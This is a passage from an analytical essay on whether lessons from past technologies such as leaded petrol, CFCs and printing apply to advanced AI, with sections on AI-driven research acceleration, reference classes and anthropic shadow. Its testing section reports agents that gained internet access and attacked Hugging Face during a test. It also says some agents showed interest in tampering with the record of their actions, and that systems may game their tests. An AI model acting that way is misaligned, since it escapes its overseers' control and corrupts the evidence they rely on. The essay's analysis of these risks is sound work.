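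*AI is Not Normal Technology* also discusses the economist Alex Imas's suggestion that people will spend more on things they value because a person provided them. It argues that this is unlikely to support enough jobs, since the market for film and television is at least 20 times as large as the market for theatre. Horses are also a discouraging precedent here, because many of the remaining horses are pets, and there are far fewer of these than there were working horses.

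### AI that helps to build AI

A technology contributes to its own development when using it speeds up work on the next version. Early steam engines did this by pumping water out of the mines that supplied their coal. Advanced AI could differ by creating feedback strong enough to keep progress accelerating.

Suppose the first doubling of AI's abilities takes time $T$ and each later one takes a fraction $r$ of the time before it. If $r$ is below 1, all the doublings together take

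$$T(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{T}{1-r}$$

Let $r$ be the ratio of each doubling time to the one before it. If the first doubling takes one year and $r = 0.8$, AI would double infinitely many times within five years. That is impossible, so something would have to slow progress first. If $r = 1$, progress stays exponential but doesn't accelerate. We can't determine $r$ from a single period of faster progress.

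The most dramatic figures are self-reported. Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for an earlier model, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae reports that METR regards these informal polls as very weak evidence. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave a much smaller figure, a 1.7-fold increase in how fast its models improve.

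METR's finding that progress had roughly doubled in speed is more independent, although it relies on Anthropic's data and benchmark index. On that index, the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the reason, and very tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. That would mean AI alone sped up progress about 1.7 times.

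Staff could be right about the 12 times and METR about the 1.7. If AI makes a share $f$ of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/12}$$

which is 1.7 when $f$ is 45 per cent. Even if AI then did that 45 per cent instantly, the total speed-up would be only about 1.8. Sustained acceleration therefore requires AI to take over more and more of the remaining work, and much of that is the kind of judgement it is still bad at. METR was told that AI mainly assists Anthropic's researchers and doesn't yet replace them, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

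There are other reasons to doubt that the acceleration will last. Anthropic's index measures tasks that are easy to check, and METR warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi believes the acceleration is real but accepts that public models alone could show just one jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise steady pace. The evidence for more than one jump comes from unreleased models, which outsiders can't examine.

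METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Both reasons are believable.

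The evidence supports the view that progress has recently roughly doubled in speed, but doesn't establish that it will keep accelerating. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. Its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. This makes past rates of improvement a weaker guide to future ones, and the work that AI can't yet do is the best reason to think they are still useful.

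### Few developers with traceable hardware

Only a few companies can build the most capable AI systems, because training them takes huge numbers of advanced chips in large data centres. Governments can find those companies and data centres far more easily than an eighteenth-century king could have inspected his subjects' potato fields. This strengthens the lesson from CFCs that an industry with a few large producers is easier to regulate. However, leaded petrol also had few makers, and they used that position to control the research on it.

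Open-weight models weaken this advantage because anyone can download and run them. OpenAI says many outside models, including open-source ones, will soon match the abilities its agents showed in July. OpenAI has a commercial interest in saying this because it sells access to closed models, but it would be surprising if rivals never caught up.

If open models are a year behind, restricting the leading companies delays the spread of each new ability by about a year. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, open models would have only a tenth of the leaders' time horizon, but they would still reach today's best level in a year. The delay is useful if people use it to fix the weaknesses that the new models can exploit.

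Hardware still limits what people can do with a downloaded model. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, some with enough computing power to run for many days, and few criminals could afford that. But in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) worries about "recipes for ruin", simple instructions that are cheap to follow and would let a small group do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today. If an AI system discovered one, people could copy it onto a sheet of paper, and tracking chips would no longer help.

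### Testing before release

Developers can run an AI system many thousands of times before releasing it to the public, whereas Thomas Austin couldn't test how his rabbits would affect Australia before releasing them there. Testing therefore makes it easier to learn about a technology while it is still easy to change, which Collingridge thought was difficult.

However, the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, and OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and getting internet access, but the people who handled the security problem in early July didn't understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such warning signs.

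OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that the guardrails on the company's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. That is plausible, since the agents weren't working under those guardrails, but the outside investigators didn't assess the claim.

An AI system may also be trying to pass its tests. Tests are good at finding ordinary faults, but a good result means less if the system knows what the tester wants to see. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. Developers should treat tests of dangerous abilities as dangerous in themselves and keep the machines used for them disconnected from everything else.

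### Debating the risks in advance

People are arguing about catastrophic harm from AI before it has happened, which nobody did for the diseases that crossed the Atlantic. This early debate makes AI a more hopeful case than the technologies whose harms took everyone by surprise, but critics also warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s and lost the argument for almost 50 years.

Nielsen gives three reasons why such arguments are hard to win in advance. If people can describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence, so the description can't show what a superhuman system would add. A convincing warning may lead people to prevent the disaster, and then nobody sees that the warning was right. People who can describe a realistic route also have good reason to keep it to themselves. Leó Szilárd and Albert Einstein had an easier task when they warned President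 Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, because they could explain which materials would split and why that would cause an explosion.

Nielsen accepts that people have coped surprisingly well with the problems technology has created so far, but he worries that far more capable AI would create new problems faster. Debate is most useful if it prepares people to learn from small failures, and it has begun to do that. Outside investigators started work within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers examine the worst ones.

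| Difference | Historical lesson it affects | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Systems choose their actions | People can correct a hazard once they understand it | Weakens it |
| Rapid improvement | There is time to study a technology in use | Weakens it, by an uncertain amount |
| AI may replace thinking | Displaced workers find other work | Weakens it if AI can do nearly every job |
| AI helps to build AI | Past rates of improvement are a guide to future ones | Weakens it if the acceleration continues |
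| Few developers, traceable hardware | A few large producers are easier to regulate | Strengthens it until open models catch up |
| Testing before release | People learn about harm only after wide use | Makes it less discouraging, mainly for ordinary faults |
| Debate in advance | Warnings come too late or people ignore them | Makes it less discouraging if companies disclose incidents |

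## What the historical record leaves out

People have worried in advance about many technologies that turned out to be fairly harmless, and some writers use this against those who now worry about AI. The argument from past fears goes like this:

1. People feared the printing press, the bicycle and television.
2. Those fears were exaggerated.
3. So fears about AI are probably exaggerated too.

Schlott's Cato article states a strong form of the conclusion in its title: "tech makes lives better, not worse". *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones*, from dossier.today, gives the fullest list of examples. It covers nine panics, from Socrates' fear that writing would weaken memory to fears about social media, and calls the historical ledger "lopsided to the point of being nearly one-sided". Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws legal advice from the same pattern,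 arguing that breakthroughs provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the resulting laws protect established companies and suppress experiments.

The law professor Matthew Tokson has replied that the history of technology doesn't support such confidence. One reason is that if every important new technology has sparked a moral panic, as a16z claims, then harmful and harmless ones cause panic equally often, and the panic about AI is no evidence of whether AI is harmful. Any estimate of AI's risk then has to come from how often important technologies do serious harm, and those technologies include leaded petrol and CFCs as well as the bicycle.

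### Whether the fears were wrong

Some warnings about past technologies were certainly wrong. According to Innovation Origins, Victorian doctors warned that the strain of cycling could leave women with a permanently contorted "bicycle face", but cycling had no such effect.

Scholars warned that cheap printed books would swamp Europe and corrupt its morals. Anyone who checked in 1490 would probably have decided that they were wrong, but printing's effects came in stages. In Microsoft's *We are an information revolution species*, the historian Ada Palmer describes bulky Bibles in 1450, pocket-sized books 40 years later, and networks of pamphleteers 20 years after that. By 1517, printers in London could publish Luther's theses 17 days after he released them in Wittenberg. dossier.today's reply to the warnings is that the Reformation, mass literacy and modern science followed. But the Reformation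 also led to more than a century of religious wars, and the Thirty Years' War alone killed several million people, though printing was only one of the causes.

With other technologies, people were right to worry but missed the main danger. A 1941 study found that most of the children surveyed were addicted to radio crime dramas. By then the German government had been using cheap radio sets for propaganda for years. In 1994 a Rwandan station urged listeners to kill Tutsis, and the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott later estimated that its broadcasts accounted for about 10 per cent of participation in the genocide. Past fears were "badly aimed", as dossier.today accepts, but that doesn't show that the technologies were harmless.

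The Kodak camera caused a panic about privacy in the late 1880s. In 1890 the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis cited instant photography in arguing for a legal right to privacy, and American courts and legislatures later adopted versions of that right. The fear was partly justified, and it looks quaint today partly because people acted on it.

The evidence on television is mixed. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro used the gradual spread of American television in the 1940s and 1950s to estimate its effect on young children, and found that, if anything, it slightly raised their later test scores. A similar study in Italy found that people who grew up with Silvio Berlusconi's entertainment channels did worse on cognitive measures as adults. Some of dossier.today's readers object that television, video games and social media are still damaging families. They may be wrong, but researchers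 still disagree about social media. Counting it as a false alarm therefore assumes what the argument is supposed to prove.

The same article cites bank tellers, whose numbers rose for decades after cash machines arrived. Those numbers have since fallen well below their peak as customers moved to online banking.

These examples all come from people who looked for panics. A fair count would need all four boxes of the following table.

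| | Serious harm followed | Little harm followed |
|---|---|---|
| People gave an early warning | Leaded petrol | Bicycles, saccharin |
| Nobody gave a warning in time | CFCs, thalidomide | Most inventions |

To know how often fears are wrong, you need to count the fears that came true as well as those that didn't, but the argument from past fears counts only the second kind. Harms that nobody feared matter too, because a society could correctly dismiss every panic and still suffer them. Doctors gave thalidomide to pregnant women as a mild sedative in the late 1950s, and it disabled more than 10,000 children. It doesn't appear on lists of foolish panics because there was no panic until after the harm had occurred.

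dossier.today also counts only technologies that are "now so woven into ordinary life" that the fear looks unhinged. This excludes anything that people gave up because it was harmful, such as the X-ray machines that shoe shops once used to fit children's shoes. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* is more careful, and concludes that most inventions had both good and bad results. *Does history say AI will kill us, take our jobs* finds that few past predictions came true, but some did.

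### If people always find a countermeasure

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has a better version of the argument. As *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his view, every technological breakthrough has led to countermeasures, in an endless game of cat and mouse. He expects this to continue, for example with personal AI assistants that block manipulative messages from other AI systems much as a filter blocks spam.

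This doesn't require past fears to have been foolish. It also gives a mechanism, so the transfer test applies to it. Spam filters work because one unwanted e-mail does almost no harm, and engineers can learn from millions of failures. The mechanism depends on early failures that are small enough to survive and obvious enough to notice. It is reasonable to expect such failures with fraud and most cyberattacks, but doubtful with a disaster that could happen only once. Countermeasures can also be slow to arrive, and the one for leaded petrol took half a century.

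Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* (2019) adds that techno-optimists appeal to history to cut off debate, even though people survive change by debating the merits of new ideas. It begins with Henry David Thoreau, who scorned the telegraph because people in Maine and Texas might have nothing important to say to each other. He was wrong about the telegraph, but we can't conclude anything about the next invention from his mistake.

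### Which technologies to count

A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new event is. Strain (2023), in *AI Fears Overblown*, puts AI in the class of general-purpose technologies and expects it to improve human welfare "like all general-purpose technologies before it". Others choose a different class and get a very different answer.

Laplace's rule of succession, which gave such different odds for the conquistadors, makes the problem easy to see. Let a "success" be a technology that causes human extinction, and let $p$ be the unknown chance that any one technology does so. The rule starts by treating every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $n$ technologies without an extinction, each value gets a weight of $(1-p)^n$, and the average is

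$$\frac{\int_0^1 p(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

| Reference class | Past members | Chance that the next one causes extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Important technologies, if there have been 100 | 100 | 1/102, about 1% |
| General-purpose technologies, on one list by economists | 24 | 1/26, about 4% |
| The nine panics on dossier.today's list | 9 | 1/11, about 9% |
| Technologies more capable than people | 0 | 1/2, or 50% |

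None of these classes contains an extinction, yet the estimates differ by a factor of about 50.

The figure of 1/102 isn't trustworthy because it depends on how finely you divide technology. Counting each kind of engine separately would lower it without anyone learning anything new. It also assumes that every technology carries the same risk, so it is a poor estimate for both a better zip and a hydrogen bomb. By the same formula, the chance that the next 100 technologies will all be harmless in this sense is 101/201, or about 50 per cent, which is far too low if most of them are things like better zips.

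The figure of 1/2 is worse because it is based on no evidence. It is just the average of the starting assumption, and the rule would give the same answer for any technology with no track record.

People are usually unsure which class is right, and that matters more than the number of past technologies. Suppose you are 90 per cent confident that AI belongs with the 100 harmless technologies, and otherwise use the empty class. The combined estimate is

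$$0.9 \times \frac{1}{102} + 0.1 \times \frac{1}{2} \approx 5.9\%$$

With 10,000 harmless technologies instead of 100, the estimate would fall only to about 5 per cent. That figure isn't reliable either, since it relies on the meaningless 1/2. But it shows that adding more harmless technologies, such as bicycles, to the list won't reassure someone who doubts that AI belongs on it.

Others compare AI to intelligent species that meet less intelligent ones. An essay in Noema objects that superior intelligence isn't the main factor in extinctions, and that its authors know of no case in which the more intelligent species wasn't human. So however many animals humans have wiped out, the only evidence is the behaviour of one species.

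Krugman finds it "somewhat odd" to consult history about radical innovations, since a transformative technology is by definition new. He does it anyway, and so do most people, because the alternative is to reason without any data. A reasonable compromise is to choose historical comparisons by mechanism. Pesticides are a good comparison for estimating how fast targets become resistant, and worm outbreaks for estimating how fast software spreads. Neither helps us estimate whether AI will kill everyone, and there may be no comparison that does.

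People can also agree about the class and still disagree about policy. A commenter on *The Technology Bucket Error* imagines a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from AI and a 90 per cent chance of abundance. Someone who believes those odds can accept that technology is generally good and still find the risk unacceptable, because the stakes are high and the course would be hard to reverse.

### What survivors can't observe

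The historical record cannot include human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it. Any civilisation that studies its past has survived so far, whether through care or luck. The absence of extinction from the record may therefore be weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) discusses the asteroid impact that killed most of the dinosaurs about 65 million years ago. A much smaller impact might have left the dinosaurs in place, and a much larger one might have killed our ancestors too. We were therefore bound to find an impact within a narrow range of sizes, so the size of its crater is a poor guide to how large impacts usually are.

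The paper measures the bias with a toy model. Suppose a catastrophe has a chance $P$ of striking a planet like ours, and that observers exist afterwards with a chance $Q$. The "anthropic overconfidence parameter" is the true chance of the catastrophe divided by the chance that observers find one in their past:

$$\eta = \frac{1-P+PQ}{Q}$$

If a catastrophe has a 20 per cent chance ($P$) of striking a planet, and a struck planet has a 10 per cent chance ($Q$) of having observers afterwards, then out of 1,000 planets, 200 are struck and 20 of those have observers. The 800 spared planets all have observers, so the catastrophe is in the past of 20 of the 820 inhabited planets, or about 2.4 per cent. Observers who took that figure as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 8.2, and the factor grows without limit as $Q$ approaches zero.

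In *Anthropic Shadow*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković, with Sandberg and Bostrom, developed this into a general warning. They argue that estimates based on observed frequencies systematically understate the risk of asteroids, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars, at least for events big enough to prevent observers from existing. The "shadow" is the set of disasters missing from the record for this reason. *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster* explains that the larger a disaster, the longer ago it must have happened for us to be here, so the worst disasters seem to become rarer towards the present even if the danger hasn't changed.

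Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that this creates a bias comparable to ordinary survivorship bias. In the toy model every planet faces the same risk, so a lucky history can only mislead. But we don't know our risk, and want to learn it from the record. Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous planets, where civilisations have a 90 per cent chance of dying out, and 1,000 safe ones, where the chance is 10 per cent. About 100 civilisations survive on the dangerous planets and 900 on the safe ones. Every survivor sees a clean record, but nine out of ten of them are on safe planets, so survival is evidence of safety.

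The same point holds in general. A record with no extinction in it guarantees that we are here to read it, so

$$\Pr(\text{clean record and we exist} \mid \text{risk}) = \Pr(\text{clean record} \mid \text{risk})$$

and the fact that we exist requires no further correction. The shadow appears only if people take their own existence for granted before they look at the evidence. The philosopher John Leslie compared this to a prisoner who faces a firing squad of 50 marksmen and finds that they have all missed. He would be foolish to shrug it off on the grounds that he couldn't have observed anything else.

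Thomas seems to be right, although philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, and some unusual ways of deciding who counts as an observer might restore part of the shadow. The dispute may make little practical difference. *A Pin and a Balloon*, which accepts the shadow, estimates that in most plausible cases it shortens the time the Earth will stay habitable by a factor of 10 to 100, which still leaves at least millions of years. The paper presents a greater concern, that a natural catastrophe may be overdue and that people could set it off, as a pin bursts an overfilled balloon.

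A commenter on the paper replies that whether past dangers have left us more fragile depends on how we survived them. A tank that got through a dozen battles by luck is no more fragile in the next one, but a plane full of holes may still be able to fly and yet be unable to land.

Even if Thomas is right, our survival is evidence only about dangers we have already faced. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* gets around the selection problem by using the ages of planets. If something in space often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. The paper uses this to derive a limit of about one such catastrophe per billion years. The method is a clever way to bound natural risks from outside the Earth, but it can't bound the risk from a machine that nobody has built yet.

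### Near misses and smaller disasters

Survival is also weak evidence against moderate risks. Two rival powers have had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the chance of nuclear war had been 5 per cent a year, they would have had only about a 2 per cent chance of avoiding one for 77 years, so we can be fairly sure that the risk was lower than that. At 1 per cent a year, the chance would have been 46 per cent, so the absence of nuclear war is little evidence against a risk of that size.

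Near misses add information because people survive to count them. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine harassed by American ships reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. If there have been ten such incidents and each had a 10 per cent chance of ending in war, the chance of escaping all ten was about 35 per cent. If each had a 1 per cent chance, it was about 90 per cent. We can count the incidents, but the chance that each would have led to war is a matter of judgement. A near miss may also show that the safeguards worked.

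The number of known near misses also depends on disclosure. The public learned about the submarine's nuclear torpedo only decades later. When a company keeps its near misses secret, its record looks cleaner and other companies can't learn from them.

Smaller disasters help us estimate the risk of larger ones because they happen more often and leave people alive to record them. Geologists estimate the risk of rare large earthquakes partly from the many small ones, since the number of earthquakes falls in a regular way as their size increases. Astronomers can count craters on the Moon, where there was nobody for an impact to kill, so the anthropic shadow doesn't affect the count. AI incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face could be similarly useful, but only for estimating the risk of larger disasters with the same cause. A thousand reports of chatbots giving bad advice wouldn't help us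 much in estimating the chance that an AI system will try to seize power.

### How people choose their cases

The historical record can't include a technology that caused human extinction, because nobody would have survived to write about it. Many other cases are missing because nobody found them interesting. Historians rarely study inventions with small effects, and a dangerous invention that people dropped early may leave only a few pages in a company archive. The remaining cases look more predictable than they were, because everyone who retells them knows which warning turned out to matter.

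In October 2026, Tooze accused people of choosing historical comparisons for comfort. When they are uncertain, they turn to stories from history with reassuring endings, which Tooze thinks are more consoling because nobody states them. People invoke fascism, which was defeated, and the nuclear arms race, which governments managed. They talk about the Manhattan Project but say less about Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

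Tooze's own objection to the Manhattan Project comparison is about money. The bomb was a government project, and closing it down wouldn't have crashed the stock market, whereas today's AI race depends on private fortunes and heavy borrowing. This is a good point, but it is also a small problem for Tooze. He learned something important about AI by asking how it differs from the Manhattan Project, so a comparison can be useful even if it fails.

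The charge isn't true of everyone who uses these comparisons. Hatz found that researchers tend to draw cautionary lessons from the failure of the Baruch Plan, and Garton Ash chose Hiroshima as his comparison. The charge is probably more accurate for speeches and newspaper columns than for research.

Tooze's test works just as well on catalogues of disasters, which have the opposite fault. Alarming histories leave out the treaty that ended nuclear tests in the atmosphere, just as consoling ones leave out Hiroshima. Miller's catalogue and the European Environment Agency's case studies both have this bias. Readers of such lists also know from the start that each case ended badly. *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* is better balanced because it starts from corporate technologies that could both improve lives and do massive harm, though its cases are still selected for being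 transformative.

### What more systematic samples found

Choosing cases by a rule and reporting every result, including the dull ones, can reduce this problem. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) partly does this. It examines how often a technology suddenly jumps far ahead of its past trend, because a sudden jump in AI could leave people little time to respond.

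The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If a new invention takes it to 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump "large" if it was at least 100 years, and "robust" if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Across 38 trends they found 88 jumps of at least ten years, but only 14 were both large and robust, and those 14 were caused by ten events.

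| Event | Measure | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
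| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Temperature at which it works | 140 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists sudden jumps in technological progress, but several of these mattered much less than their size suggests. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it ran at a loss for years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send a 98-word message. Some famous inventions are not on the list. The paper reports that penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling quickly.

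Whitney's cotton gin raised the amount of cotton cleaned per person by only 10 to 25 years' worth of progress, though the data are poor. Two obscure earlier improvements look much larger, but that may be because records from the time are thin. American cotton production seems to have grown as fast before Whitney's gin as after it, which supports Ron's view that British demand was the main cause. People who choose cases by fame would have picked Whitney's gin and missed the two earlier improvements.

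About 32 per cent of the trends contained at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts warns against using this figure as the chance that AI will make such a jump. The researchers picked trends they thought likely to contain jumps, so the figure is at best a loose upper limit for technology in general. Grace lists what a more random sample would look like as an open question.

*A prior for technological discontinuities*, by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, estimates how often technologies have discontinuities, or sudden jumps in progress. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably didn't choose them for their jumps. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't, and he called the discontinuity big in 12 of the 50 (24 per cent). Guessing that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, he estimated that about one technology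 in ten has a large, robust jump at some point.

His sample is better, but his measurements are much rougher, because he mostly relied on each technology's Wikipedia entry. He admits that his interest in the subject may have led him to see too many jumps. For AI, he raised the estimate from 10 to about 30 per cent based on his opinion of AI rather than on history, and he says the adjustment wasn't principled.

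AI Impacts also found that 15 of its 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden jump is a warning that faster progress may follow. The two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate, but two trends are too few to be reassuring, and the data for both ended by 2018.

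A commenter on Sempere's post questions whether any of this is useful. The commenter argues that with enough hindsight and enough measures, almost anything looks continuous to somebody, and that what matters is how it looks to the people it affects. European ships improved over centuries, but the commenter asks whether that progress looked continuous to the Aztecs or Tokugawa Japan. Similarly, an AI company might see its models improve smoothly every month, while a hospital or government that checks once a year sees a sudden jump.

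The studies also measure progress rather than harm, so they can't settle the argument from past fears. A comparable study of harm would start with a list of technologies compiled for another purpose, search the records of each for early warnings and later damage, and sort the technologies by whether they had warnings, harm, both or neither. Researchers would have to define a warning in advance, since nearly every technology has drawn complaints, and report undecided cases, such as social media today, separately. Such a study could show roughly how often early warnings about technology have been right. It couldn't estimate the chance of extinction, because surviving researchers would find no human extinctions in the record, whatever the true risk had been.
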